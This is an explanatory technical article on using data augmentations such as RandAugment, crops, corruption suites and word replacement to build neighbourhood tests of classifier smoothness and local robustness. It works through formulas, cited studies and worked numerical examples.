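# Choosing Data Augmentations to Test Model Smoothness and Local Robustness

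## What a neighbourhood test measures

Data augmentation means making altered copies of the examples in a dataset, for instance by rotating a photograph a few degrees or swapping a word in a review for a synonym. Engineers mostly use it to get more training data from a limited supply of labelled examples, but the same copies can also test a finished model. Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes) calls a product review positive, then calls it negative after a synonym replaces a single adjective. The first answer was less reliable than it seemed. A neighbourhood test quantifies this sensitivity to small changes.

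The score depends on which augmented copies the tester makes. A model may be robust to rotation but not to changes in word order, or the reverse, so a score always describes a model together with an augmentation.

### From one input to a score

The test starts with an input x and a sampling distribution, written q(x'|x) in the literature, which gives the probability of drawing each altered copy x' of x. For photographs, the tester might rotate x by an angle drawn uniformly between −30 and 30 degrees. Rotation is then the transformation, 30 degrees is its strength, and the neighbourhood of x is the set of all copies these rotations can produce. The tester draws some copies, runs the classifier on each, and measures how much the answers agree, then averages the results over every input in a test set.

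One simple way to summarise the answers is neighbourhood invariance, the measure that Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, introduced. It is the largest share of an input's copies that the classifier puts in one class. For a classifier f and N copies x'₁ … x'_N,

μ(f, x) = max over classes j of (number of copies with f(x'ᵢ) = j) / N

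Ng and colleagues draw ten copies of each input and count the original as an eleventh. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels eight of a review's eleven copies positive, two neutral and one negative. The score is the share with the most common label, which is 8/11, or 0.73. With three classes and eleven copies, the score can range from 4/11 to 1, since at least four copies must share a label. If two more reviews score 11/11 and 6/11, the average over the three is 0.76.

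Nobody had to know whether the review really was positive. The formula contains no correct label, and a model that called eight copies negative would have scored 0.73 as well. The measure is about steadiness, and whether steadiness goes along with accuracy is something only experiments can settle. (The share of the top class is one score among several, and eleven copies is one sample size among many.)

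### Smoothness, robustness and invariance

Smoothness and neighbourhood invariance are different properties, although people use the terms loosely. Smoothness is how little the model's whole output, including its probabilities, changes as the input moves. The textbook definition is Lipschitz continuity, which requires that the output never change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input has moved. Suppose a two-class model's probability for "positive" falls from 0.95 on the original to 0.55 on the copies. The model isn't very smooth there, but its neighbourhood invariance is 1 because its answer never changes. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is much smaller, but it does change the answer.

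Local robustness concerns a model's answers near a given input, usually compared with its answer on the original. If the original is one of the eight positives among the eleven copies, seven of the ten fresh copies match it, so the average robustness is 0.70. If the original is the lone negative, none of the ten match it and the average robustness is zero. Neighbourhood invariance is 0.73 in both cases because it counts the original the same as every other copy.

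Local robustness also has a worst-case form, in which one changed answer anywhere in the neighbourhood counts as failure. Results on the two forms can differ greatly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), a standard classifier got 75% of small photographs right when they were rotated by random angles of up to 30 degrees, but only 25% when a search picked the worst angle in that range for each photograph.

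### Distance balls and transformations

Early work on the robustness of image classifiers mostly defined nearness by pixel values. An image's neighbours were all the images whose pixel values lay within a set distance of its own, forming a ball around it. This definition is precise, and images inside a small enough ball do look alike. But as Engstrom and colleagues point out, images can also look alike when they are far apart by this measure.

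Shifting a thin stroke by one pixel can move an image further in Euclidean distance than adding faint speckle to every pixel. Suppose a black image of 28 by 28 pixels has a vertical white stroke, one pixel wide and 20 tall, where black is 0 and white is 1. Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white, so the distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3. Changing all 784 pixels of the original by 0.1 gives a distance of only √7.84, or 2.8. A ball around the original that is large enough to contain the shifted stroke therefore also contains speckle more than twice as strong, with changes of over 0.2 per pixel.

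A transformation neighbourhood is defined by operations rather than distance. For example, it might contain everything one can reach by rotating an image up to 30 degrees or shifting it up to three pixels. The two kinds of neighbourhood test different things. Engstrom and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained to withstand bounded pixel changes. It got 88% of randomly rotated and shifted digits right, while an ordinary classifier got 94%, so training against pixel changes had not helped with rotations and shifts.

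Text has no natural ball around an input. Pixel values can change by small amounts, but words are discrete, so nothing lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "dull". Language models do represent words as vectors, but most points near a word's vector correspond to no word. Counting edits is also a poor measure of closeness, because "the film was not good" is one insertion away from "the film was good", while a faithful rewording may share hardly a word with its original. A text neighbourhood therefore has to come from operations on language. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020) observe in *SSMBA* that shifting or rotating an image quickly gives a nearby example, but few simple operations on a sentence reliably preserve its meaning.

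### Staying near real data

The usual reason for limiting which altered inputs a test uses is the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. Pixels picked at random almost never form a recognisable image, so recognisable images must occupy a very small part of the space of pixel values.

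Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the radius around a data point increases. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. Each image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 150,528 pixel values in their set-up, but they estimated the dataset's intrinsic dimension at between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. As a check, they ran the method on artificial images whose generator had only ten free settings, and the estimates settled around ten.

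This is decent evidence for low dimension and weaker evidence for a single surface. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial and say that nobody can be sure a real dataset samples a surface at all. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces of differing dimension. If that is right, images in one region can vary naturally in more directions than images in another, and a fixed set of transformations may cover the neighbourhood well for some inputs and sparsely for others.

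Adding random noise to every pixel almost certainly turns a photograph into an image no camera would produce, and a model's behaviour on such images may not matter. A slight rotation or change of brightness gives another plausible photograph. Augmentations like these are an easy way to vary an input while staying close to the data.

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, an earlier version of the neighbourhood invariance study, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) defined the neighbourhood as the part of this surface within a distance r of the input. The surface is unknown, so they sampled from augmentations instead, and they noted that each choice of augmentation implicitly defines its own surface. The published version drops the surface and defines the neighbourhood as whatever a set of transformations below a given strength can produce. The score therefore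 doesn't require the manifold hypothesis to be true, although the hypothesis is a reason to prefer some augmentations to others.

### Why the probabilities matter

Two testers can agree on the neighbourhood and still get different scores, because q(x'|x) also determines how often each copy is drawn. Suppose a two-class model predicts one class for rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction and the other class beyond that. Both testers allow rotations of up to 30 degrees.

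- One draws angles uniformly. Two thirds of them fall within 20 degrees, and the score tends to 0.67.
- The other draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at 30. Small angles now dominate, and the score is about 0.96.

The scores differ even though the model and the set of possible copies are the same. Such differences can also change which of two models ranks higher, even when both get the same treatment. Suppose a second model changes its answer only between 5 and 10 degrees, in both directions. Under uniform draws it scores 0.83 and beats the first model. Under normal draws, which land in that band about 30% of the time, it scores 0.70, well below the first model. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted the angles that fooled ImageNet classifiers, with scattered bands of failure and correct answers in between.

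A report of a neighbourhood test should therefore give the sampling rule as well as the maximum strength. The rule takes one line to state for rotation, but it is easier to overlook for text, where a language model that proposes replacement words may return the same two or three likely candidates in most draws and almost never return the others.

### Where the idea comes from

The ancestors of the test are training methods. Ordinary training minimises the average error at the training examples themselves. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaced each example with a small cloud of probability around it and minimised the average error over the clouds:

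R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for example i, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and Pᵢ is the cloud, which corresponds to q in a neighbourhood test. The obvious choice is a round cloud, but for reading printed characters they described clouds that stretch along the directions of rotation and shifting, which are already transformation neighbourhoods. They also described a term for unlabelled examples that compares the model's output at nearby points with its output at the example itself. In a toy problem with 20 labelled and 100 unlabelled points, adding this term cut the error from 5.0% to 4.3%.

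Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, made the label-free comparison a measure in its own right, local distributional smoothness:

LDS(x) = −max KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r)], over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. In the formula, r is the small change that disturbs the model's probabilities most, and the training objective favours keeping that disturbance small. This measure differs from neighbourhood invariance in using both a distance ball and a worst case. The worst case was a deliberate choice, and the journal version, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), cites earlier findings that smoothing a model with random noise often leaves it vulnerable in one particular direction. The 2017 paper also drops the minus sign,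 so a high LDS means a smooth model in the 2015 paper but a rough one in the 2017 paper.

Consistency training is a broad family of methods that penalise a model when its output on an altered input differs from its output on the original. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) tested whether the kind of alteration matters by replacing simple noise with stronger augmentations, including random image operations and translation into another language and back. They wrote the augmentation as a distribution q(x̂|x). With only 250 labelled images, their classifier reached an error of 5.43% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their explanation was that Gaussian noise makes only local changes, while a good augmentation can change an input a great deal without changing its correct answer. A neighbourhood test also relies on the correct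 answer staying the same.

### What people use it for

The main use of a neighbourhood test is to compare models when labels are missing, typically under domain shift, where the data a model is applied to differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a classifier trained on reviews of one product category may have to rate reviews of another. Ng and colleagues assume that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same across domains, so a given review deserves the same number of stars in every domain. They then ask whether models with higher invariance on the new data are also more accurate.

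The study compares the two orderings of models using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For every possible pair of models, the orderings agree if both place the same model higher. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. With four models there are six pairs, so if invariance orders one pair wrongly, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. The study covered 4,644 models and more than 100 pairings of training and test domain. On a group of test sets that differ from ImageNet in various ways, tau was 0.72 when the copies were made with random combinations of image operations. Leaving ties aside, that means invariance ordered about 86% of pairs correctly.

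Predicting the accuracy itself requires labels for some of the target data. Ng and colleagues fit a straight line, accuracy = a·μ + b, to models from other training domains, using those models' true accuracy on the target data. On the same ImageNet group, the predictions missed by 11.9 percentage points on average, which is too much for most decisions about deployment. The miss was only 1.3 points for sentiment classifiers built on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, with another language model rewriting parts of the text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), in a discussion of models' internals, still lists neighbourhood invariance among the ways to anticipate behaviour on unfamiliar data, although the score can be computed from the model's answers alone.

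Scores for single inputs are also useful for finding the fragile ones. An average of 0.9 for a two-class model could mean that every input scores 0.9, or that four fifths of the inputs score 1 and the rest score 0.5, with predictions split evenly between the classes. Engstrom and colleagues found something closer to the second case with rotations and shifts. Most images failed under only a few of the transformations they tried, but a sizeable minority failed under at least a fifth of them. Sorting a test set by μ, lowest first, puts such inputs at the top for a person to inspect.

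## Image neighbourhoods: RandAugment, crops, erasure and corruptions

RandAugment alters a photograph by applying a few operations picked at random from a short list. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues designed it for training image classifiers in *RandAugment* (2019), and Ng and colleagues later used it to define neighbourhoods. An earlier method, *AutoAugment* (2018), used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to choose the operations, their probabilities and their strengths from about 10³² possible settings. RandAugment simplified this to a choice of two numbers, and the resulting classifiers were about as accurate, sometimes more so.

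### RandAugment step by step

The two numbers are N, how many operations to apply, and M, the strength they all share. RandAugment makes one copy of an image as follows.

1. Pick one of 14 operations, each with probability 1/14.
2. Apply it at strength M, choosing the direction at random if the operation has one, such as clockwise or anticlockwise.
3. Repeat on the result until N operations have been applied.

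The table gives the 14 operations with the standard ranges listed in *Deep AutoAugment* (2022). The meanings of the contrast and colour values come from *Learning Data Augmentation Strategies for Object Detection* (2019).

| Operation | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leaves the image alone | none |
| Rotate | Turns the image | −30 to 30 degrees |
| Shear-x, shear-y | Slants the image horizontally or vertically | −0.3 to 0.3 |
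| Translate-x, translate-y | Shifts the image | −0.45 to 0.45 of its width or height |
| Contrast | 0 gives plain grey, 1 the original | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Colour | 0 gives black and white, 1 the original | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Brightness | Darkens or lightens; 1 is the original | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Sharpness | Blurs slightly or sharpens; 1 is the original | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Posterize | Stores each colour with fewer bits, so that shades merge | 4 to 8 bits |
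| Solarize | Inverts pixels brighter than a threshold | threshold of 0 to 256 |
| Autocontrast | Stretches the darkest tone to black and the lightest to white | none |
| Equalize | Evens out how often each brightness level occurs | none |

Cubuk and colleagues measure strength on a linear scale where 10 is the top of an operation's range. Suppose RandAugment applies two operations (N = 2) at strength 4 (M = 4) to a photograph 200 pixels wide. The first draw is rotate, clockwise. The maximum rotation is 30 degrees, so the image turns four tenths of that, or 12 degrees. The second draw is translate-x, to the left. The maximum shift is 0.45 of the width, so the image moves 0.18 of its width, or 36 pixels. The probability of drawing these operations and directions in this order is (1/14 × 1/2)², or 1 in 784.

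M limits each operation separately, so the total change can exceed that limit. If both operations had been clockwise rotations, the image would have turned 24 degrees.

### What a given strength means

For rotations, shears and shifts, a higher M always means a bigger change, but for some colour operations this depends on how the code maps M to the operation's setting. If M runs from the bottom of the contrast range to the top, M = 0 gives a factor of 0.1, which is almost plain grey, and M = 5 gives exactly 1, which leaves the image unchanged. Under the same mapping, solarize gets milder as M rises. At M = 10 its threshold is 256, above the maximum pixel value of 255, so the image doesn't change. Code can avoid both problems by using M to measure distance from the original image. A tester has to check which convention the code follows, because raising M may otherwise make some operations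 milder.

The strength scale also differs between implementations. PyTorch's *RandAugment* applies two operations at strength 9 by default, but it divides strength into 31 levels. If those levels split the 30-degree rotation range evenly from zero, strength 9 is a rotation of 9 degrees, compared with 27 degrees on Cubuk and colleagues' scale.

Ng and colleagues set the strength at 15 but don't convert it into degrees, so the size of their distortions depends on which scale they used. If the original scale is continued past 10, as Cubuk and colleagues did in one experiment, a strength of 15 gives rotations of 45 degrees and shifts of two thirds of the image's width. On an evenly spaced 31-level scale, it gives rotations of 15 degrees and shifts of less than a quarter of the width. Shifts on the first scale would push many objects out of the frame, which would rarely happen on the second.

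The operations and their ranges also vary between papers. *Meta Approach to Data Augmentation Optimization* (2020) adds Invert, which turns a photograph into its negative and isn't in the original RandAugment. It also uses a contrast range of 0 to 2, and at 0 the image becomes a uniform grey that can't be classified. So "RandAugment, strength 15" doesn't identify a neighbourhood without the list of operations and their largest settings in degrees, pixels or factors.

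### The distribution it implies

With a single operation, RandAugment's sampling distribution is an equal mixture of 14 simpler ones:

q(x'|x) = (1/14) × [q₁(x'|x) + q₂(x'|x) + … + q₁₄(x'|x)]

Here qₖ is the distribution that operation k produces by itself. In the simplest form of RandAugment, M stays constant and these distributions are very narrow. Rotation at strength 4, for example, turns the image exactly 12 degrees in one direction or the other. If only the five geometric operations can go in either direction, a photograph has 19 possible copies, including the unchanged original, so ten draws will almost always include a repeat.

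Cubuk and colleagues also tried drawing M at random during training. A test can do the same to include milder changes between the original image and the maximum. The 2022 version of the central study sets the strength parameter to 15, but the 2023 version calls 15 the maximum. If the strength was fixed in both, the models were tested only on large changes. If the 2023 version also used lower strengths, its tests included small changes too, and its scores would probably be higher.

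Applying more operations makes the neighbourhood much larger. There are 196 ordered sequences of two operations and 2,744 of three, before counting directions. Order can matter because shifting an image and then rotating it puts the object in a different place from rotating it first.

### Why a mixture is forgiving

If solarize makes the images in a dataset unrecognisable, a neighbourhood built from solarize alone can't separate good models from bad ones. Ng and colleagues argue that when an augmented copy has no well-defined correct answer, the model's output should be close to random, and the invariance of every model tends towards 1/k, where k is the number of classes.

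In a mixture with one operation per copy, solarize affects only 1 copy in 14. If a ten-class model's predictions never change under the other 13 operations but are random on solarized images, its score tends to 13/14 + (1/14 × 1/10), or about 0.94. Other models lose a similar amount, and their scores still reflect their differences on the remaining operations. Ng and colleagues attribute RandAugment's strong results on both photographs and digits to this effect.

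Stacking operations weakens the protection. Solarize is applied at least once to 14% of copies when N is 2, and to 20% when N is 3. The protection also depends on most of the 14 operations suiting the task. For a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, seven of them (contrast, colour, brightness, posterize, solarize, autocontrast and equalize) alter the tones it needs. With three operations per copy, seven copies in eight will include at least one of these.

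Training experiments also suggest that a mixture of operations can work well even if a few of them are poor. Cubuk and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random subsets of the 14 operations. Adding rotate to a subset raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, while adding posterize lowered it by 0.3. But accuracy tended to rise with the number of operations, and the full list did well even though it included posterize. In a similar comparison in *AutoAugment*, a classifier trained with the learned settings had an error of 2.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.1% for one trained with random operations, probabilities and strengths.

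These results are only indirect evidence about testing, because an operation can improve training without preserving the correct answer. Cubuk and colleagues note that operations that take images outside the training distribution can also help a model generalise. The best strength for training also depends on the model. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, their narrower network did best with one operation at strength 2, while a network five times as wide did best with two operations at strength 14. Ng and colleagues took their maximum strengths from the settings recommended in the papers that introduced each augmentation. Those settings are a reasonable starting point, but they were chosen for training, and a strength that helps a large network train may be too high to preserve the correct answer in every test copy.

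### Neighbourhoods from one kind of change

A neighbourhood built from one kind of change is easier to interpret. If a model scores badly under rotation alone, the tester knows what upset it. The central study's main image neighbourhoods had these settings:

| Neighbourhood | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Strength 15, one operation | Strength up to 15; three operations for ImageNet models, one for smaller models |
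| Translation | Not included | Up to 10% of the image's size along both axes |
| Random erasing | Up to 33% of the area, aspect ratio 1/3 to 10/3 | Same |
| Flip and crop | Mirrored half the time; crops down to 8% of the area, aspect ratio 3/4 to 4/3 | Same |

**Translation** is the mildest transformation. The 10% limit is about three pixels on a 32 by 32 image, so whole-pixel shifts allow only 49 positions, including the original. On an image 224 pixels wide, the limit is 22 pixels. Even the largest diagonal shift keeps 81% of the picture, and Ng and colleagues say that translation almost always preserves the information a classifier needs. RandAugment shifts images much further, by up to 45% of the width at strength 10.

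Ng and colleagues used **rotation** at settings of 20 and 30 degrees in a side experiment on digits. Rotating or shifting an image leaves empty areas at its edges, and PyTorch's function has a setting for how to fill them. If the fill is black, the copies have black corners that few real photographs have, and the model may change its answer because of the corners. Cropping the rotated image removes them but also cuts off part of the scene.

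**Colour changes** alter brightness, contrast or saturation without moving any objects. They suit tasks where shape determines the correct answer. The side experiment on digits included all three, and the scores from them ranked models about as well as those from most of the geometric changes.

**Random erasing** covers a rectangle of the image. In a 32-by-32 image, a rectangle covering about a third of the area could be an 18-by-18 square or, with an aspect ratio of 3, a bar about 11 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. A dog in a photograph will usually still be recognisable beside such a bar, but a handwritten 1 could be completely hidden behind it.

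**Flip and crop** mirrors the image half the time, cuts out a rectangle and enlarges it to fill the frame. The smallest crops cover 8% of the image, which is about 82 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, or roughly a 9-by-9 square. If the crop's area is drawn uniformly between 8% and 100%, about 18% of copies will show less than a quarter of the original image.

The 2022 version presented flip and crop as a baseline for RandAugment and erasing. Erasing and flip and crop both ranked models poorly on small images, and Ng and colleagues suggested that the two might poorly reflect the true surface of natural images. In 2023 they offered a more specific explanation, that both operations often leave nothing to classify. The new ImageNet results support this, since both worked much better on those larger photographs. The operations didn't change, so the difference must come from the images, the models or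 both.

### How the content decides

A horizontal flip preserves the label of most photographs of animals but not of most digits. A mirrored 3 isn't a digit, and a mirrored 2 looks more like a badly written 5. Crops can change the correct label for both kinds of image. A small crop from a photograph of a cat on a lawn may contain only grass, and if the classifier has no class for grass, none of its labels describes the crop.

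An altered copy sometimes has a different correct answer from the original, which is worse than having no correct answer. For example, a mirrored "b" is a "d". If a letter classifier reads both correctly and half the copies are mirrored, its answers split about evenly and its neighbourhood invariance is a little over 0.5. A worse classifier that calls both letters "b" scores 1, so the test ranks the two models in the wrong order. Erasing can also change the correct answer, since covering the left side of an 8 may leave what looks like a 3.

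In medical imaging, whether an augmentation preserves the correct label depends on the task as well as the image. Mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart point to the patient's right, as it does in a rare condition called dextrocardia. A pneumonia classifier should still give the same answer, but if the task is to detect misplaced organs, the flip has changed the correct diagnosis. Colour changes raise a similar problem in photographs of moles, because doctors treat uneven colour as a warning sign of melanoma. A colour factor of 0.1 removes nearly all of that evidence, though the mole's outline stays the same.

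Results from training show the same dependence on content. *AutoAugment* found that settings learned on CIFAR-10 helped only slightly with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while settings learned on SVHN itself helped more. RandAugment did well on both without any change to its list. A tester with an unfamiliar kind of image can use the broad mixture as a first attempt, but should look at some copies from each operation and drop the ones that change the answer. (Removing an operation also changes q, so every model in the comparison needs the shorter list.)

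### Fixed corruption suites

A corruption suite is a fixed, shared test set of damaged images. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It contains 75 damaged versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, covering 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each.

People normally use such a suite to measure accuracy, which requires labels. It can also serve as a neighbourhood, with the original photograph and its 75 damaged versions as the copies to score. This treats the strongest damage as just as likely as the mildest, so it may make sense to leave out the strongest levels, where some objects become hard for people to recognise.

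The suite covers problems that RandAugment mostly misses. Real cameras produce noise and motion blur, and RandAugment includes neither, although its low sharpness settings blur images slightly. The suite's files are also fixed, so every model is tested on the same images and there is no confusion over strength scales. However, testing one model on all 75 versions and the originals takes 3.8 million classifications, compared with 550,000 for ten random copies of each image and the originals. The suite is also made from ImageNet photographs, so it is of little use to someone testing a model on X-rays, who would have to apply the same kinds of damage to their own images.

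Developers can also train on the corruptions themselves. The ImageNet models that Ng and colleagues evaluated include more than a dozen named for a training treatment such as fog, frost, motion blur or JPEG compression. A network trained on fog should be stable under fog, but that stability may be a poor guide to how it handles anything else. It is harder to train for random draws from a wide mixture of augmentations, though many models have trained with RandAugment too.

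### Neighbours from generative models

A generative image model can also make the copies. One common method uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. The tester adds some noise to a photograph and has the model remove it. The result resembles the original but differs in its details. The amount of noise sets the strength, because more noise erases more of the photograph for the model to fill in. Other methods change an image according to a written instruction, such as "the same dog, in snow".

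Generative models can make changes that no list of pixel operations can produce. Rotating a photograph of a dog turns the whole picture, but a generative model can turn the dog's head while the background stays still, or replace a lawn with a beach. Such changes are closer to the differences between one real photograph and another.

Generating the copies takes far more computation than RandAugment, which needs only simple arithmetic on the pixels. Making ten copies of each of 50,000 photographs would require 500,000 generated images, each usually taking many passes through a large network. The strength is also harder to interpret. A rotation of 20 degrees means the same for every photograph, but the same amount of noise may change only the fur of a large dog in one picture and remove a small bird entirely from another.

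The generator's mistakes can give the better classifier a lower score, as with the mirrored letters. Suppose the generator is asked to vary photographs of wolves and turns one copy in ten into a husky. A classifier that recognises both animals will change its answer on those copies and score about 0.9, while one that calls any dog-like animal in snow a wolf will score 1 if the snow stays.

Another kind of error is harder to spot because each copy can look fine on its own. If the generator has mostly seen cows on grass, it may put grass under a cow that was standing on a beach. The copies then drift towards typical photographs, on which the classifier is likely to do best, and the score reflects too little of its performance on unusual ones. Comparing the copies with the originals side by side can reveal this drift.

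Early comparisons favoured simple operations for training. *AutoAugment* describes an earlier system whose generator proposed sequences of operations to produce images that a second network couldn't tell from real ones. From the same baseline error of 7.7% on CIFAR-10, the earlier system reached 5.6% at best and *AutoAugment* reached 4.5%. *AutoAugment* attributes the difference to optimising accuracy directly, while the earlier system only tried to keep altered images similar to the training data. Cubuk and colleagues also thought that generating whole training images was less beneficial than learning sequences of ready-made operations. Both comparisons show that looking realistic is not enough to make an altered image useful, but they concern training and predate modern diffusion models, so they don't settle which copies make the better test.

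## Text neighbourhoods from word replacement

The simplest way to alter a text is to replace a word or two. Methods differ mainly in where the new words come from, which can be a thesaurus, a table of word vectors, a random draw from the vocabulary, or a language model that predicts which words would fit.

This section compares the methods using one invented product review, "The battery lasts all day and the screen is sharp." The altered copies below illustrate what each method can produce and are not the output of a program.

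None of these methods guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, note that many transformations preserve the correct class only with high probability, and that some researchers call this probability the safety of a method. Safety falls with each replacement. If each new word has a 95% chance of preserving the answer, and the errors are independent, ten new words preserve it only about 60% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for long texts, since one wrong word rarely changes the star rating a long review deserves.

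### Synonyms from a thesaurus

Synonym replacement takes four steps.

1. Choose the words to replace. Programs usually skip stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "and" and "is".
2. Look up candidates. WordNet, an English lexical database, groups words into sets of near-synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word.
3. Discard unsuitable candidates. A part-of-speech filter removes verbs when the original word is a noun. A similarity filter compares the sentence before and after the change, usually as vectors, and rejects candidates that move it too far.
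4. Put one of the remaining candidates into the sentence in the right grammatical form.

A good copy of the review would be "The battery lasts all day and the display is sharp". A program that doesn't match the original word's grammatical form might produce "The battery endure all day and the screen is sharp", because a thesaurus lists verbs in their base form.

The wrong-sense error is harder to prevent. "Sharp" can mean crisp or pointed, but a customer would not write "The battery lasts all day and the screen is pointed". Suppose a thesaurus lists eight adjectives for "sharp" across all its senses, and only two of them can describe a picture. A program that picks at random will be wrong three times in four. The part-of-speech filter removes verbs such as "vet" from the replacements for "screen", but it doesn't remove "pointed" from those for "sharp", because both words are adjectives. Kobayashi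 (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, gives an example from WordNet, where one set for "actor" contains "player" and "thespian" and another contains "doer" and "worker". He concludes that synonym replacement also needs a way to choose the right set.

The first set for "actor" also contains "histrion", which is correct but so rare that many readers wouldn't know it. A classifier may change its prediction on "the histrions are fantastic" only because the word wasn't in its training data. The test then measures the classifier's vocabulary as well as its stability, which is reasonable only if its future users will use such rare words.

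Kobayashi's main complaint is that few words have a close synonym, so the method can alter only a small part of the vocabulary. This limits the size of the neighbourhood. The review has five words that aren't stop words (battery, lasts, day, screen and sharp). If each had three good synonyms, there would be 15 copies with one word replaced and 90 with two. In practice a word like "day" may have none, and the program will keep altering the same few words.

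### Synonyms from word vectors

A table of word vectors can supply candidates that a thesaurus lacks, including slang and product names. Each vector is a list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. To replace a word, the program picks from the words whose vectors are closest to that word's vector.

But antonyms also occur in similar contexts. People write "the screen is sharp" and "the screen is blurry" in otherwise identical reviews. The made-up counts below show how often four adjectives appear near three nouns. Each row of counts is a vector, and the last column gives its cosine similarity to the vector for "sharp". The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for words that never share a neighbour.

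| Word | Near "screen" | Near "picture" | Near "knife" | Similarity to "sharp" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1.00 |
| crisp | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.89 |
| blurry | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| pointed | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.55 |

A threshold of 0.8 would remove the thesaurus's error, "pointed", but keep "blurry". Raising the threshold doesn't help, because it would remove "crisp" before "blurry". Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but they come from the same kind of evidence. One remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors after training to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart, but it needs lists of both, so a thesaurus is required again.

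Word replacements that change the correct label may do little harm in training. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) reports an argument that replacing words with their neighbours in vector space discourages a model from tying a label to a single word. These errors matter more in a neighbourhood test. If "sharp screen" becomes "blurry screen", the test will penalise a classifier that correctly changes its answer.

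### The four operations of EDA

Easy data augmentation (EDA) adds three cruder operations to synonym replacement. Jason Wei and Kai Zou published it in 2019 as a way to make better use of small training sets. The descriptions in the table follow *eda nlp*, the page that accompanies their code.

| Operation | What it does | Illustrative copy |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces n random words, excluding stop words, with random synonyms | The battery lasts all day and the display is sharp |
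| Random insertion | Puts a synonym of a random word, excluding stop words, in a random place, n times | The battery lasts crisp all day and the screen is sharp |
| Random swap | Exchanges two random words, n times | The screen lasts all day and the battery is sharp |
| Random deletion | Removes each word with probability p | The battery all day and the screen is sharp |

A rate parameter, alpha, sets the approximate share of words that each operation changes. The default is 0.1, so n is 1 for the ten-word review. Ng and colleagues also set a maximum of 10% of tokens (words or parts of words) when they used EDA for neighbourhoods in the 2023 study. The code always makes at least one edit, so a four-word review has a quarter of its words changed even when alpha is 0.1. In a dataset of mixed lengths, short texts therefore get a stronger test than long ones.

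Deletion instead removes each word independently with probability p. When p is 0.1, the chance that all ten words of the review survive, leaving the copy identical to the original, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023) identifies other sources of duplicates. A chosen word may have no synonym, or a second swap may undo the first. The paper's revised program, REDA, rejects duplicates. A tester should do the same or at least count them, because a classifier always gives identical texts the same label. If three of ten copies are identical to the original, four of the eleven votes are guaranteed to agree.

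Synonym replacement is the least likely of the four operations to break the grammar. The other three often break it, although the swap in the table happens to produce a fluent sentence that praises the battery for being sharp. A sentiment classifier should still label that sentence positive, but a classifier that identifies which component a customer likes and why should change its answer.

Negation is the more serious problem. If the review had ended "and the screen is not sharp", deletion would remove "not" from one copy in ten, turning the complaint into praise. Swapping can have the same effect, as in "The battery lasts not day and the screen is all sharp", where "not" and "all" have traded places. Synonym replacement usually leaves "not" alone because it skips stop words, and most lists of stop words include "not". Bayer and colleagues warn that inserting random words can invert a meaning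 by adding a "not", but EDA inserts only synonyms of words that aren't stop words, so it is unlikely to do this.

Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) argue in *AEDA* that deleting words loses information, and propose inserting random punctuation marks instead. This keeps every word in its original order, as in "The battery, lasts all ; day and the screen is sharp", so no negation can disappear. In their experiments, classifiers trained on such copies beat those trained on EDA copies on all five datasets. The resulting neighbourhood is very safe but very narrow, since it tests only whether stray punctuation changes the model's output.

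### Random tokens as a crude comparison

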